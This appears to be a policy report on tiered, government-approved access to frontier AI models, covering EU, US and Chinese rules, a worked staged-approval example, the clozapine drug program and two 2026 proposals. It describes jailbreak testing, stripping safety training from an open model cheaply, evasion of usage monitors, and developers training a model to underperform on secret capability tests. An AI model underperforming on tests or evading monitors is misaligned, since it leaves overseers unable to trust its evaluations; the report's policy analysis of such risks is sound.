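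The EU's AI Act legally requires these developers to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole EU market. Developers that have signed the Code can use it to show that they comply, while others must show this some other way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer could therefore run a tier to meet this duty, but could also meet it with strong default safeguards alone.

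No U.S. federal law appears to require AI developers to verify users before giving them access to a capable model. California and New York have passed laws on frontier developers, but these deal mainly with safety plans and incident reports. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers, but the proposal covered rented computing power, not the use of a finished model. For almost three weeks, the June 12 order came closest to a verification law, because Anthropic would have had to verify users' identities to keep serving Americans.

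Since January 2023, China's rules on "deep synthesis", which cover AI-generated text, images and sound, have required providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone or ID number. The rules don't require a legitimacy review or reserve stronger models for users with a good reason to need them.

| Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|
| June 12 letter to Anthropic | Binding while in effect, on a disputed legal basis |
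| June request to OpenAI | None, though officials could have followed it with an order |
| US executive order and August framework | Voluntary for developers |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a recognized way to show compliance |
| EU AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks | Binding, with fines |
| China's deep-synthesis rules | Binding, for identity only |

### The parts an approval regime would need

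An approval regime built on tiers would let a government decide, stage by stage, how widely a developer may offer a model. It would need at least six parts, most of which exist only in fragments:

| Part | What it settles | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Named decision-maker | Who allows each expansion | The NSA director designates covered models, but no single US official answers for the review |
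| Entry standards | Who may join each stage | Each developer's own criteria, and an unpublished government standard for trusted partners |
| Required reports | What the developer must disclose, and when | Incident reports under EU and some state law, plus Anthropic's promises, but no duty to publish wrongful approvals or refusals |
| Minimum observation period | How long each stage must last | None |
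| Tests for promotion | Which results allow the next stage | A classified test of capability, but no published pass mark for safeguards |
| Power to reverse | Who can pull a model back, and why | The European Commission's recall power and US export controls |

The order gives the government up to 30 days to examine a model before trusted partners receive it. It does not require anyone to examine what happened during the restricted stage, when those partners have access, before the model is released to the public. A tiered regime would need a second review at that point, because otherwise the restricted stage only delays the release.

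It also matters who makes the decision. The NSA knows a lot about hacking and can keep test results secret. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own interest in which flaws stay open, and a small hospital could not easily ask it why an application failed. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on oversight of frontier AI, wants a civilian agency in charge. Such an agency could still ask the NSA to run the tests. Anthropic and the government already decide jointly on applications for Specialized Access, which covers one small group of users.

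An agency with the power to reverse an approval should publish what would trigger a reversal, or the next jailbreak could lead to another sudden shutdown. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding is right, it would have scored very low on added capability, and an agency using the scale would probably have asked for a fix while the model stayed online. But the companies drafting the scale would benefit from a lenient one, so an agency should set the thresholds itself.

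### One model from 50 organizations to the public

Suppose a civilian agency has to approve each stage for a new model that is very good at hacking. It publishes these rules before the developer applies:

| Stage | Who has access | Minimum time | What must happen before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | The agency's testers | 30 days | Testers measure the model's abilities and find no reason to keep it in-house |
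| Organizations | 50 vetted organizations | 60 days | At most one of 100 false applications passes the check for individuals, and staff catch 45 of 50 planted cases of misuse within a day |
| Individuals | 5,000 verified people | 90 days | Paid attackers find no severe jailbreak of the default safeguards in 1,000 hours |
| Public sample | A random 1% of ordinary users | 14 days | Nobody finds a severe jailbreak |
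| Public | Everyone | No minimum | The agency can still move the model back |

While the 50 organizations use the model, the agency's testers invent 100 applicants with forged documents and made-up careers, and four pass. The agency refuses to open the next stage. The developer starts calling referees on phone numbers it finds in public registers. The testers try again with 100 new identities, and only one passes.

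For an agency that would tolerate a false-acceptance rate of 5%, a limit of one accepted fake out of 100 gives reasonable confidence that the true rate is below 5%, at least for the kinds of forgery its testers used. If the true rate were 5%, one or none would get through by chance only about 4% of the time. Two or fewer would get through about 12% of the time, so a limit of two would give the agency less confidence.

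Moving to public access requires different evidence, because a clean record among vetted people is weak evidence of how everyone else will behave. Suppose that on the fifth day of the public sample, a researcher reports a severe jailbreak. The agency moves the model back one stage. The public sample loses access, but the 5,000 individuals and 50 organizations keep working while the developer repairs the safeguards. Anthropic had no such stage to return to on June 12, because the order depended on nationality, not on whom the company had vetted.

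The weakness of this design is that it is slow, with minimum periods that add up to 194 days. If Fable 5 had entered the process on June 9, the day Anthropic released it, the public would have received it on December 20 at the earliest. By then, Anthropic had released its successor, Fable 5.2.

The agency could save time by separating tests of the model from tests of the program. The false applications and planted misuse test how well the developer vets and monitors users, and those results remain useful when the model changes slightly. A modest update might then need only the 30 days of government testing and the two weeks with a public sample, for a total of 44 days. A much stronger model should go through all the tests again, because it would attract more determined impostors.

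### What happened with clozapine

Drug regulators have restricted products to approved users for decades. In 2007, Congress authorized the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) for a dangerous medicine. The strictest programs allow only certified doctors to prescribe the drug and only certified pharmacies to supply it, and they require patients to enroll.

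Clozapine has one of the longest records. It can help people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, but it occasionally destroys the white blood cells that fight infection. The FDA approved it in 1989 on condition that patients had regular blood tests, a rule known as "no blood, no drug". *Reducing Clozapine-Related Morbidity and Mortality* (Honigfeld et al., 1998) covers the first five years of the maker's patient registry. Of 99,502 patients, 382 developed the most severe form of the blood disorder and 12 died. Earlier rates implied about 995 cases and up to 149 deaths.

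The FDA relaxed the restrictions as evidence accumulated. At first, patients needed a weekly test for as long as they took the drug. Because most cases occur in the first months, the FDA later allowed patients with stable results to be tested every two weeks after six months and monthly after a year. In 2015, it merged several registries into one program and lowered the blood count at which a patient had to stop treatment.

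The program also did harm. When a redesigned system started in November 2021, doctors and pharmacists had so much trouble with it that within days the FDA let pharmacies supply the drug without the system's authorization. Three years later, the agency's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the program's requirements were no longer necessary. The FDA ended the program in June 2025, having judged that doctors could manage the risk with the warnings on the label and that the paperwork was keeping patients from a drug they needed. The agency still recommends blood tests.

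An AI regulator could relax its requirements when the evidence supports it, as the FDA did with clozapine. Every blood test gave the FDA evidence about the risk, and the agency used the results to decide which patients needed fewer tests. The nearest equivalent for AI would be routine reports, in a common format, on confirmed misuse, wrongful refusals and planted tests. But the clozapine program lasted 36 years in one form or another, and for part of that time it probably kept some patients from treatment without good reason.

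The comparison fails in an important way because attackers, unlike clozapine's side effects, can adapt to the rules. An attacker may forge information, or behave well through an observation period whose length the agency has published and wait for monitoring to become less frequent. A good safety record is therefore much stronger evidence for a drug than for an AI tier.

Clozapine also differs from frontier models in who bears the risk. Patients accept a danger to their own health in return for treatment, but a hospital that an attacker breaks into with a model's help has not agreed to the risk. The drug also stays the same, so evidence from 1995 was still useful in 2025, whereas a developer may replace its model before a regulator has finished reading the first year's reports.

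### Two proposals from 2026

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that regulators should decide who may use which AI systems. Their plan, which circulated in the autumn, has three tiers:

| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Education | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| AI for Exploration | Research and development | Identified users, with controls that tighten as capability rises | Open or restricted |
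| Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable systems and most consequential work | Vetted organizations, with full records | Not downloadable |

A regulator would score each system on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and demonstrated safety. Each score points to a tier, and the highest one decides:

*T* = max(*T*<sub>capability</sub>, *T*<sub>autonomy</sub>, *T*<sub>domain</sub>, *T*<sub>usage/safety</sub>)

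Suppose a company offers a tutoring program for schools. Its declared use would put it in Tier 1 and its capability in Tier 2, but it can work for long periods and act online without supervision, which puts it in Tier 3. A company therefore can't avoid the Tier 3 rules by describing a powerful agent as a teaching aid.

The same rule would make the plan far stricter than current practice. Many coding agents already in public use can work for hours with little supervision, so they might end up in Tier 3, which is for vetted organizations. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra to everyone despite its Critical rating, which it probably could not do under this plan.

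The plan also classifies systems more than it approves them in stages. Good safety evidence earns a system the broadest access within its tier, but doesn't move it below the tier set by its capability. A model could therefore leave Tier 3 only if the regulator changed the thresholds. Toh and Jain give a general formula in which access may widen until expected risk reaches a limit set by the regulator. But nobody can yet measure that risk well enough to put numbers in the formula, so an agency would still need promotion tests like those in the example.

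Toh and Jain recommend that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define the tiers and oversee access. This would address a weakness of the current arrangement, in which each developer judges its own safeguards. But it would require expertise that most governments are still building. Toh and Jain also acknowledge that the science of evaluating models is young.

The second proposal concerns which rules a government could enforce once people are using a model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the main legal thresholds for frontier AI depend on the computing power used in training and attach no duties to later use. Yet a model can become more capable after training if a user gives it more time to reason or connects it to tools. Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of models. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already uses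 the underlying technology commercially.

This result is less encouraging than it sounds, because the rating shows only that the technology exists, not that it would withstand an attack or satisfy a regulator. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 and gave the same rating for five, so the individual ratings are reasonable but not precise.

Ansari then considers who might try to defeat each mechanism, from an ordinary user to the company running the model. The mechanisms work against users of low or medium ability when the company cooperates. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A company could, for instance, tell the regulator that it is serving one model while serving another.

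OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies with reputations to protect, so a regulator would usually face the easier case, but it still should not rely entirely on their reports. Inspectors could use undercover accounts to check whether customers receive the model and safeguards the regulator approved. This would require no new technology.

Ansari also explains why banking rules don't transfer easily. Proposals to verify customers who train large models cover a few big buyers who rent computers for months. Requests to a finished model are far more numerous, and software sends many of them automatically. Checking each one would be slow and intrusive. A tier avoids much of this by checking the user once and then monitoring the account, though it is still vulnerable to stolen accounts.

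### Objections to approval by tiers

On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic roughly 100 users for Mythos 5 and OpenAI about 20 for GPT-5.6. The limits didn't have to match, since the models were different, but neither company could point to a rule that explained them. Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to all. Developers' own standards also differ, so the same testing firm may qualify with one developer and fail with another. An agency could require the same evidence and reports from every developer while still letting them restrict different capabilities. Firms could then reuse most of an application, and refusal rates could be compared across developers.

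Capture is harder to prevent. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials presented the framework, and smaller developers fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the text. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Clozapine is a warning here too. Its maker at first sold the drug only with its own blood-testing service, for about $9,000 a year, and stopped bundling them after antitrust complaints.

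It is reasonable to keep the exact test questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on them and avoid the "covered" label. That reason doesn't apply to the deadlines, the entry standards or the appeal process, and attackers would learn little from those beyond what is already in Anthropic's published criteria.

The length of the delay has already been negotiated. A May draft of the executive order gave the government up to 90 days, some in the industry wanted 14, and Trump signed an order with 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Each extra week keeps a model from some attackers and many defenders, so the right length depends on what the agency learns in that time. If testers find most problems in the first ten days, the other 20 are hard to justify. An agency could commit to a deadline after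 which the model moves to the next stage unless the agency gives a written reason to wait. This would prevent unexplained delays, but an understaffed agency might miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through.

Tiers could also become permanent. An official who lifts a restriction too early may be blamed for an attack, while hardly anyone will notice the flaws that defenders could have fixed with earlier access. Restrictions should therefore expire, perhaps after six months, unless the agency renews them with fresh evidence. For drugs, the law requires reviews of a REMS after 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year. On that schedule, the first review of a frontier model might come after several newer models had replaced it.

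The objection about open-weight models has no good answer. The August framework leaves them out, and Axios reported that it expressly disclaims any restriction on open models after release. This spares smaller developers a burden, but it also exempts the Chinese open-weight models that most worry officials in Washington. Including open-weight models would help only before their weights are published, and only where a government has authority over the developer. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from an open model for less than $200 of computing, and they concede that some developers will publish powerful weights whatever the rules are.

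An approval regime should plan for open-weight models catching up with restricted ones. The agency could test each major open-weight release within days and drop a restriction when the open model matches what the restricted model can do. It would have to compare them carefully, because an open model that equals the restricted one at finding flaws may still be much worse at exploiting them.
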